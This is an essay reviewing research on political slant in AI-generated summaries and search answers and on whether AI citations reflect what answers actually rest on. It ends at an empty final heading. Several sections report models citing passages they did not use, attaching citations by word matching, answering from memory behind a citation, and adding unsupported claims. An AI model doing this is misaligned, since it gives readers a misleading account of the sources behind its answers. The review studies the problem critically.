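Two systems that retrieve the same pages can still give opposite impressions of the minimum wage, because each has to reduce thousands of words to a paragraph. Suppose both retrieve the Congressional Budget Office's report on a $17 minimum wage and its notes on the research. One system writes that the increase would lift 400,000 people out of poverty, that the extra joblessness would equal 0.4% of the workforce, and that many studies find little or no effect on employment. The other writes that the increase would put 700,000 people out of work, raise prices and add $46 billion to deficits, and that many studies find substantial job losses.

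Every statement in both summaries is accurate according to the CBO's documents. The summaries differ in which half of the CBO's remark about the research they use, which effect they mention first, how they express the job losses and what they leave out.

Models can slant summaries left or right on request. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and had Gemini 3 Pro label the slant of the results. When xAI's Grok 4 was told to lean left, Gemini labelled 95% of its summaries as left. When it was told to lean right, Gemini labelled 83% as right. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 89% and 61%. The test measured slant but not accuracy, so some of these summaries may have distorted facts as well as selected them.

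Few people ask for a slanted summary, however, so it matters more for AI search how models handle opinionated sources without being asked to slant them.

### Tone and vocabulary

By default, AI summarizers sometimes make political writing milder and seldom add a slant. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, which all have built-in AI summarizers. An AI judge compared the slant of each article with the slant of its summaries. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, but most slanted articles kept their slant. Of the neutral articles, 95% received a neutral summary.

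The summaries toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. The gap for Republicans appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express the two stances differently. A summary would preserve criticism that consists of reported events, such as a court ruling, better than praise that consists of adjectives. Models may also play down praise in general, as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found in summaries of product reviews, but that would have affected praise of Democrats too.

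Whether this amounts to a slant against Republicans depends on what one counts. Because the sample had about five times as many articles hostile to Republicans as favourable ones (4,203 against 835), the summarizers softened more hostile articles than favourable ones, roughly 950 against 340. A Republican reader would therefore see less hostility overall. But among the articles that kept their stance, the ratio of hostile to favourable rose from about 5 to 1 to more than 6 to 1.

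The audit also measured only part of what makes a text one-sided, since the judge rated framing, tone and evaluative language. If an article about the "job-killing" minimum wage never mentions poverty, a summary can drop the adjective and still leave poverty out. The summary would probably score as more neutral than the article, but readers would get the same selection of facts with fewer clues that somebody had selected them. Xia and colleagues raise a similar worry, noting that tone and emphasis can convey how urgent an event is and make a journalist's bias easier to see. The summaries reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, but anger may be part of the argument in an article by a cleaner living on $7.25 an hour.

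A model's summary can be milder than the article and still more loaded than the one an editor would write. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with summaries written by people. In one case, the human summary said a study had found that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". A summary counted as framed if it gave the event an identifiable interpretation. In political news, people framed about 53% of their summaries, and nearly all the more capable models did so more often.

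Most of those models date from the time of GPT-4 or earlier. Three other models did most of the labelling, and an expert disagreed with about a fifth of their "framed" labels, though Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the rates for this. The comparison still usefully complements the browser audit. A single sentence has no room for a second point of view, so the choice of what to say matters more.

Academic sources can convey an outlook through their vocabulary. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested whether this vocabulary passes into models' answers. They collected 1,117 articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted hydroxychloroquine and other treatments that health agencies had not approved. They analysed which words tended to occur together and used the results to pick out texts typical of several outlooks.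 They then measured how closely four models' answers resembled those texts, with and without retrieval, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

For texts that endorsed disputed treatments, retrieval raised the average similarity in meaning from 0.80 to 0.87 and the average similarity in word use from 0.66 to 0.72. For texts about research ethics, it changed neither average. So some of the sources' language carries over, but similarity is a poor measure of agreement. "Hydroxychloroquine reduced deaths" and "hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths" are almost the same sentence by this standard. Part of the increase may also be due only to the answers using terms from the retrieved articles.

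An instruction, rather than a document, produced the clearest change of stance in the study's examples. Gemini 2.0 was given no sources in either case. When asked plainly, it answered that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not an effective treatment. It called the combination promising when the prompt described the outlook of the articles promoting it and asked for an answer that reflected that outlook.

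Sampling temperature made much less difference. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* tested five settings from 0.1 to 0.9. Answers resembled the sources least at 0.1, the most predictable setting, and most at moderate or high settings. For Qwen, the model that followed the sources' language most closely, the score for similarity in meaning peaked at 0.864 and stayed above 0.85 at nearly every setting. Adjusting the temperature would therefore do very little to keep a source's outlook out of the answers.

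An instruction to stay neutral had a larger effect, but it changed GPT-4o mini's vocabulary more than its meaning. If this holds generally, most of the content of a neutral-sounding answer may still come from a partisan source.

### Views that go missing

Omissions are harder to study than loaded words. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. They changed one fact in the source and checked whether a model then assigned the same summary a lower probability, as it should if the summary relied on that fact. After they controlled for the effect of rewording alone, the method scored about 0.6 at telling included facts from omitted ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

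Parliamentary debates avoid this problem because their transcripts record exactly who said what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. They then had another model reconstruct each person's speech from the summary alone, which left it with nothing to work from if the summary had ignored that speaker. Finally, they compared the reconstructions with the original speeches.

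Speaking order had a large effect on how well the models covered each person. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 covered early speakers best, while the smaller models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 covered late speakers best and left out many people in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected by order. Speakers of languages with less material online were also covered less well, even when the models worked from official English translations.

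The Claude models also covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully. The summaries differed mainly in how much of a speech they included, not in how accurately they reported it, so a fact-checker would have missed the difference. The analysis allowed for when each person spoke but not for the length or clarity of the speech, so some of the gap could come from the speeches themselves, for instance if left-of-centre members made more specific proposals.

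Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues evened out the coverage of early, middle and late speakers by having the models summarize each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal) before combining the results. This did not remove the advantage of the left-of-centre parties. With Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only after the change, because its ordinary summaries had left out too many speakers for a comparison.

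A similar procedure could help with answers about the minimum wage. A system could extract the position and main argument from each retrieved page before writing anything, so that even a restaurant owner's page ranked seventh would reach the final step. That step would still involve a choice, and the parliamentary results suggest that a model's leaning could affect it.

Studies disagree about how much order matters outside parliament. In tests with up to five documents on political questions, *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma relied more on the first documents, while Qwen spread its attention more evenly. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models from the same three families summarize left, centre and right articles on the same event. They tried four orderings and found no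 significant effect, but their sets of articles were under 5,000 words. They also scored each summary as a whole rather than tracking each author, which could hide the loss of any one article. In a system built on Llama or Gemma, the top-ranked page might get extra weight.

Huang and colleagues also found that the summaries gave too little space to centrist material and too much to partisan material, which seems to contradict the browser audit. But a browser condenses one article, while a model that combines several has to select what to include from each, and sharply stated positions may be easier to pick out. AI search also combines sources, so the reassuring results for single articles may not apply to it. The finding depends on a program that labels each sentence as left, centre or right, which is hard to do. Larger models were not consistently fairer, and mid-sized ones often did best.

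Summaries can also underrepresent unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans for their views on tariffs and had 18 models summarize them. A separate model scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who believed most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. They were 0.03 lower on average for opinions that a program had identified as unusual, while groups chosen at random differed by no more than 0.002. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the first two gaps were about 0.02 and 0.04.

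These gaps are small, and a short summary has to lose something. Few editors would save space for one of the unusual opinions, that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. But rarity is a bad guide to an argument's quality. If 40 pages on the minimum wage are about jobs and prices and one is about whether anyone should have to work full time and still be poor, a summary of the common themes could leave out the only page that directly addresses the evaluative question.

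### Sentences the source does not support

Models also add claims that the source does not support. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) examined whether these additions lean in one direction. They had a model write one neutral question about each of 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, and told four models to answer from the article alone. An automated checker flagged every sentence that the article contradicted or did not support. It flagged 7.8% of sentences from GPT-4o mini, about 14% from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and 21.3% from DeepSeek 7B.

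A classifier then labelled the flagged sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning. It labelled 67.5% of them left-leaning across articles from left and right sources, and still 63.2% when the article itself leaned right. The three open models also had much higher uncertainty over word choice in the flagged sentences than in the others. This is consistent with a model guessing from what it learned in training when it can't find the answer in the article. If so, the model's own leaning would reappear where the grounding fails.

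These percentages cover only unsupported sentences, so the effect on a typical answer is much smaller. When GPT-4o mini answered from right-leaning articles, 7.8% of its sentences were unsupported and 61.9% of those were classed as left-leaning, or about 5 in every 100 sentences. Another 3 were unsupported and classed as right-leaning, so the excess on the left was about 2 in 100. For DeepSeek, the corresponding figures were about 14 and 7. An answer of three or four sentences from GPT-4o mini would usually contain no unsupported sentences.

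Even this excess may not be real, because the classifier is the weakest part of the study. Wang and colleagues trained it on headlines and article openings, and it labelled 74% of test articles correctly. They then applied it to single sentences, which contain far less information. It had no neutral label, so it would label even a sentence like "The vote is on Tuesday" left or right.

Wang and colleagues reply that the classifier labeled only 53.4% of a balanced set of articles left-leaning, well below the share for the flagged sentences. It correctly identified 77% of left-leaning articles and 70% of right-leaning ones. If those rates held for single sentences, the classifier would be understating the effect, and the true left-leaning share for right-leaning articles would be about 71%. But if it correctly identified 77% of left-leaning sentences and only half of right-leaning ones, it would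 label roughly 63% of an even mixture left-leaning, which is the published result. We can't determine from a test on articles which of these cases is closer to the truth.

A natural check is to run the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers. If it also labelled 63% of those as left-leaning when the article leaned right, the result would reflect the classifier or the models' general style, rather than what the models make up. Wang and colleagues report no figures for supported sentences, so their finding is a good reason to look for a leftward drift in unsupported claims, but not yet good evidence of how large it is.

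All four models are also small and old by current standards, but newer products still add material. In the browser audit, which collected its summaries in early 2026, the articles did not support 14.7% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted another 2.5%. Edge had the lowest combined share, about 12%, and Chrome the highest, about 23%. The tasks and checkers differ too much to compare these rates with those of the older models.

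Unsupported sentences can still be true. When Xia and colleagues checked a sample by hand, most of the problems were loose wording or added background that tended to be true, and fewer than 1% of all sentences were made up. If a model reads an article about lost jobs and adds the CBO's poverty estimate from memory, the article doesn't support that sentence, but the addition probably improves the answer.

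## Do citations show what an answer rests on?

A model can write a sentence from memory and then put a link after it. A reader who sees the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cited after a claim about the minimum wage will probably assume that the claim came from the CBO. In tests on factual questions, the models usually followed their documents, but they also cited documents for claims that came from memory. Checking whether the cited page supports the claim can't reveal this when the page matches what the model remembered. Value judgements raise a further problem, because common grading rules don't require citations for them.

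### Correct, faithful, complete

An answer's citations can be correct (the page supports the sentence), faithful (the model relied on the page) and complete (every statement that needs a citation has one). Any one of these can hold while the other two fail.

Suppose a model writes from memory that the federal minimum wage is $7.25, cites a government page that gives the same figure, and gives no source for its next claim, about job losses. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the answer's citations are incomplete. Another model takes its job-loss figure from the CBO's report but writes 7 million instead of 0.7 million, and gives no source for its claim about poverty. Its citation is faithful because it relied on the report, but incorrect because the report doesn't support the figure. Its citations are also incomplete. A third model answers from memory and then links every sentence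 to a page that shares a few words with it. Its citations are complete, but none of them is correct or faithful.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a citation must be correct to be faithful. The citation to the misread CBO report would be neither correct nor faithful under that definition.

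A single sentence can also have incomplete citations. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, so a reader needs both to check the answer. They tested 18 models on questions for which they knew the required documents, and scored the citations only when the answer was right. When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. When the answer combined several Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the required documents and Llama 3.3 70B cited 49%.

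The models were best at citing the document that contained the answer word for word, and worse at citing documents for the earlier steps. This is a problem for contested questions, where people tend to disagree about the earlier steps.

### Planting a name in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write grounded answers, cites documents it didn't use. They tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of 1,444 real user questions answerable from Wikipedia.

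For each question, the researchers gave the model five Wikipedia passages and had it answer with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that answer, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

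Nobody could learn from a Nixon speech who played Apollo Creed, so the model must have cited it because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign of post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then searches for a document that seems to support the answer.

The result depended on which passage they doctored. The model cited 12% of the passages taken from unrelated questions (116 of 936), 57% of those it had earlier judged relevant but not cited (273 of 476), and 55% of those it had cited for some other statement (290 of 525). These counts exclude the cases, about a third, in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer.

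The widely quoted "up to 57%" is therefore the highest of three results from an artificial test. It doesn't mean that 57% of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

Even the 57% may overstate the problem. A passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" is arguably some evidence about who was in the film, which might be why the model cited relevant passages so much more often than random ones. Wallat and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the doctored passage. It repeated its original statement in 57 of the 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it had originally cited. Most doctored passages were evidently not enough on their own, but the test isn't very sensitive, because the model repeated the statement less than half the time even with its original sources.

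The genuine sources also stayed in place throughout the main test, so the model could have read the actor's name in one of them and then cited the Nixon passage as well. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ attaches some citations by matching words, but much weaker evidence that its answers come from memory.

### Repeating the test, and reversing it

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original source. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

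This happened for 14.0% of statements on NaturalQuestions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The stricter format probably explains part of why these rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%. Khan and Bhuyan also included cases where the original statement didn't reappear, which lowers the rate.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Two did no better or worse than the original model, and the third did slightly worse on web text. These results give no sign that training for correct answers also teaches a model to cite what it used. The experiment was large enough to detect most changes of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a change of a couple of points.

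Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the model may just have been following instructions in this test. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage contained the words of the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this ambiguity by altering the passages. They chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked again. The model's new answer shows whether it used the passages (the new number) or its memory (the old one). When they changed the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5 7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the altered passages.

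| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, how many had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for nearly all their answers from memory, about as often as they did for answers from the documents. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about whether an answer came from memory or from the documents.

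The rates partly reflect how believable the false numbers were. Qwen2.5 7B kept to the answer in its memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years from the real one, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century away. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, though the answer should then mention that the source gives a different one. The 14B model often did something close to this. When altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date, added the real one and warned that the source might be wrong. The 7B model followed its altered passages faithfully and reported, without comment, that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

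This test can detect a model's reliance on memory only when the documents contradict that memory. In 220 cases Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without documents, and in 191 of those it still followed the altered passages. In ordinary use, a good page and the model's memory usually agree, and the model would write the same sentence with or without the page. There may then be no clear answer as to which one it relied on.

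The models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and most are small. The closest evidence on a recent leading model is in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which gives GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" of 0.417 on scientific questions, against 0.758 for a pipeline that corrects its own citations. It concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mostly from what it learned in training. But the score measures correctness, meaning how well the cited documents support the answer, so it can't show where the answer came from.

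All these studies also used factual questions, so extending their results to value judgements is an inference. A model that leans one way on the minimum wage has a verdict before it reads any documents, much as Command R+ already had the actor's name. But in experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, verdicts on contested questions shifted a lot with what the model read, so documents may change such verdicts more easily than they change a model's answer about a famous date.

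### When the system chooses the citation

A system can add citations after writing the answer, while writing it, or before.

Adding citations afterwards does not ensure that they are faithful, because the answer already exists when the search for support begins. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Yet this method often scores best. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared it with citing while writing, mostly using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of general questions, the best system that cited afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, and the best one that cited while writing included 37%. Human judges found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the others. Citing while writing was more precise. On a set of claims to verify,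 it scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the reference citations, while citing afterwards scored about 75% on both measures.

For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. This is sensible for checking a date, because a page that confirms the date is useful however the model produced it. But reputable pages support either verdict on the minimum wage, so finding one that agrees does little to show that the model's verdict came from the sources.

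If the model cites while writing, the citation may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. Command R+, Qwen and Llama all cited this way in the tests above.

The strictest method is to select the evidence first and then write each sentence from the passages selected for it. Buchmann and Gurevych say that this enforces a strict mapping between evidence and answer, but it requires several calls to the model and a longer wait. It can guarantee that the model had the cited passage in front of it when it wrote the sentence, though the model may still have drawn on its memory. The guarantee also requires the system to enforce the selection, not just ask the model to follow it. Command R+ picks the documents it will cite before it writes, but for 522 of the 1,444 questions it then cited fewer than it had picked.

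Selecting passages before writing the answer doesn't show why the model picked them. Similarly, Tuchman's reporter had the minister's quotation before he wrote the article because he had gone looking for it.

### Tracing reliance inside the model

Other researchers ignore the citation marks and look for signs of reliance in the model's own calculations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first found the words in an answer whose probability changed when the model could see the documents, then calculated which words in the documents had most affected that change. Depending on the settings, the results matched human judgements in about 79% to 87% of cases, averaged over five languages. But the human judges had labelled which documents supported the answer, so this agreement is again mainly evidence of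 correctness.

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, derives citations from attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some earlier words than to others as it writes. The method finds the single part of the model whose attention best follows the supporting sentences, and cites whatever that part was attending to. These citations scored between 82.7 and 86.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and coverage, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o when asked to write its own. One model trained to cite scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with those read from its attention, so its attention was evidently a better guide to the supporting text. These scores, too, come from an AI judge of support. The submission's limitations section also describes a different project, so its results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

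van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides to cite at all. They asked it the same question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made it start or stop citing. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not one of the strongest influences, as one would expect it to be if the citation recorded where the answer came from.

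When Van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, it supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, but the researchers can't say how separate because they did not map how the model produces its answers. They also studied only one small model on single-fact questions. If name matching is common in other models, though, a model could cite the CBO for a sentence about the minimum wage simply because the sentence and the source both mention it.

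Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods for telling whether an answer came from memory or from documents, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time and measuring the effect scored about 0.61 on average. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the documents, and scored about 0.79. Even those mostly detected whether the model already knew the number, not whether it had used that knowledge to answer. If a service had used their detector to warn readers, more than half of the warnings would have been wrong.

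The usual test of a citation, checking whether the passages support the claim, scored 0.51. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result. The researchers had altered every passage, so the cited page contradicted the remembered number and a careful checker should have noticed. The four checkers they tried were probably too weak to catch one changed year.

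Most of these methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Outsiders can test whether a page ChatGPT cites supports a sentence, but only OpenAI could trace whether the model used the page.

### The step with no source

Suppose a system answers the minimum-wage question by reporting that a $17 minimum would leave 0.7 million more people jobless and 0.4 million fewer in poverty. It cites the same CBO report for both figures, the citations are correct, and the model really did take the figures from the report. The system then concludes, without a citation, that the gains outweigh the losses.

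The word "so" makes the verdict look like a deduction from the figures. On these two effects alone, the verdict follows only if one person leaving poverty matters more than 1.75 people losing work (0.7 divided by 0.4). The CBO doesn't provide that weighting. Someone who weighted the two equally would reach the opposite verdict from the same figures.

Common tests of citation quality would probably give this answer full marks. *LongCite* (2024), which trains models to cite long documents and grades the results, has an AI judge decide whether each uncited sentence needed a citation. The judge's instructions exempt any "summary, reasoning, or inference based on the previous response", and the third sentence appears to qualify. *Reading Citations from Attention* uses the same grading and gives an exempt sentence a score of 1, the same as a fully supported one. The answer would then score three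 out of three for coverage. LongCite also instructs the model to leave the citation empty for reasoning and inference, so a model that gives no source for its verdict is following its instructions.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a lenient score that skips uncited sentences the sources don't support but still penalizes uncited sentences they do support. This leads to the same result, because the score would skip the example's verdict and give it two out of two.

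Broader tests of grounding have similar gaps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) counts a response as accurate if the supplied text supports every claim that needs support. The judge in *RankJudge* (2026) extracts only factual claims and accepts "reasonable inferences or synthesis" from several statements as grounded. A judge could pass the verdict because it isn't a factual claim, or because it seems like a reasonable inference from two factual claims.

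The faithfulness tests wouldn't detect it either. Abbas and colleagues' test requires a number they can change, and the verdict doesn't contain one. Khan and Bhuyan discarded any answer with an uncited sentence, so they would have excluded an answer whose verdict had no citation.

The exemptions are reasonable because some sentences don't need a source. *WebCiteS* (2024), a collection of cited summaries of Chinese search results, doesn't require one for the remark that papaya can taste bitter for several possible reasons. A strict judge might still treat "outweigh" as a claim that needs support. None of these projects reports a trial on value judgements, so the prediction that the verdict would pass is based on their written rules.

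A missing citation also doesn't prove that the model supplied the verdict itself. The model may have taken it from a newspaper editorial among the retrieved pages without citing it. A reader can't tell which happened, and the two cases call for different remedies.

A developer could also require a source for verdicts. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal questions, requires a citation after "every factual or normative claim". This works fairly well in law because a statute can settle what the law requires, but no document can settle how to weigh jobs against poverty. Under such a rule, the model could cite the House committee Democrats' statement for its verdict. The citation would be correct, and readers would at least learn that the weighing came from a partisan source.

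The model might still have reached the verdict first and found the Democrats' statement afterwards. An experimenter could test this by replacing that statement with the one from the Senate Republicans and asking again. If the verdict reversed, it had rested on the source. If the model still found that the gains outweigh the losses, and only changed or dropped the citation, it had weighed them itself.

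## Do readers check the sources?

Readers of AI summaries seldom open the cited pages. Some check in other ways, usually by running their own search, and people may check more when a question is contested than when they want a bakery's opening hours. But citations tend to raise trust in an answer even when the links are wrong.

### What people click

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on how AI summaries affect clicking. In early 2026, 1,065 people in the US kept a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

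When a search produced an overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites), while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. The overview therefore reduced these clicks by 38%. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so the difference very probably comes from the overview itself.

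The experiment also shows that people read little when they get only a list of links. They opened no outside page in 54% of searches without the overview, compared with 72% with it. Someone who asks about the minimum wage and gets ten links will probably open one of them or none. The overview therefore usually replaces a look at some headlines and perhaps one page, rather than a careful comparison of sources.

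Few of the remaining clicks went to pages the overview cited. In a later article on their research, Agarwal and Sen write that these pages received about 8% of all clicks. People therefore opened about three cited pages for every 100 overviews if "all clicks" covers only searches with an overview, or about ten if it also covers searches without one.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports an even lower rate. In the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that people still clicked less on pages with a summary after allowing for the type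 of query and differences between people.

The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Pew reran the searches in April to see which links the summaries cited, and some may have changed since March. It also counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person visited. Google disputed the findings and called the methodology flawed, according to the trade site PPC Land.

In surveys, by contrast, about a third of people say they often click on the sources. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure. Even if that third made all the clicks, and everyone searched equally often, they would have clicked in only 3% of their visits. People may better remember the times they checked than the times they didn't, or they may give the answer that sounds more responsible.

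People follow links from ChatGPT less often than links from Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside site from it in those ten months. But many ChatGPT sessions, such as requests for help with a letter, involve no search and give the user no sources to open. The rate for answers with citations must be higher than 5.4%, though the data can't show by how much.

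### Checking on contested questions

These figures are averages across all kinds of searches, but someone deciding how to vote on the minimum wage has more reason to check sources than someone looking for a bakery. The browsing data offer only hints about whether people check more when they have more reason to. PPC Land reports that, in a revised version of Agarwal and Sen's paper, hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks to searches for information but had no clear effect on searches for a particular website or a purchase. Overviews therefore seem to reduce clicking most when people want to learn something. Shi and colleagues found that people followed links in 12.9% of ChatGPT sessions that took place while they were mostly browsing academic sites. The task evidently makes a difference, but about seven in eight of these sessions still led to no outside page.

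*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on contested questions, in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The questions covered politics, science and other subjects, and one asked whether renewable energy or carbon capture was more effective against climate change. Although their only task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each system's references. They interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on 12%.

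The best evidence on policy questions comes from *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), in which 372 people wrote a short argumentative essay using an AI search assistant. The topics were universal health care, stricter regulation of social media, and gene editing that future generations would inherit. Each essay had to cite at least four sources. The assistant's answers contained about 26 citations per person, but people opened a source only 1.2 to 4.5 times on average, depending on how the page displayed the sources. In every group, people cited sources more often (about 5.4 times per essay on average) than they opened them, so they must have cited many pages they had not opened. The participants were paid to write these essays, and people with a personal stake in the question might read more.

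Counting clicks on citations also misses people who check by other means. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. For all six questions, 82 people consulted pages other than AI tools, while 63 never did. Only 1% of these pages came from links supplied by the chatbot. A web search button beside the chatbot must have encouraged people to search for themselves, so the amount of checking may be different in ordinary use.

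On questions of value, a separate search is a better check than following the citations, because it might turn up a study the answer left out. But in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more ordinary web pages were not measurably more accurate, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results are confusing.

More worryingly, people were no more likely to consult the web when the chatbot was wrong. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, and those who trusted chatbots more checked much less. If people behave the same way with political answers, they will check a slanted answer no more often than a fair one, and those most inclined to believe it will be the least likely to check.

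### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They chose whether to check, so they may have lost trust because of what they found, or checked because they already had doubts.

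Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, with or without references. Some references were valid, while others were broken or made up. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and the invalid ones did so as much as the valid ones.

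This supports the premise that citations lend authority, which Tuchman's newsroom observations could not test on readers. The support is weaker for politics. Five of the nine questions were policy debates, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Of these, only civilian oversight of the police showed a statistically significant increase in trust from references, while gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy and health care did not. An analysis of a single topic can miss a small effect, but it would make sense for references to raise trust less when readers already have firm views.

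References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers. They raised trust from a low starting point, since participants trusted the same text less when it was presented as AI-generated than as ordinary search results. But more trust doesn't necessarily mean a change of opinion. Li and Aral asked whether the answers seemed accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and someone could rate an answer on the minimum wage favorably on all of these and still oppose a raise.

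### Making sources easier to see

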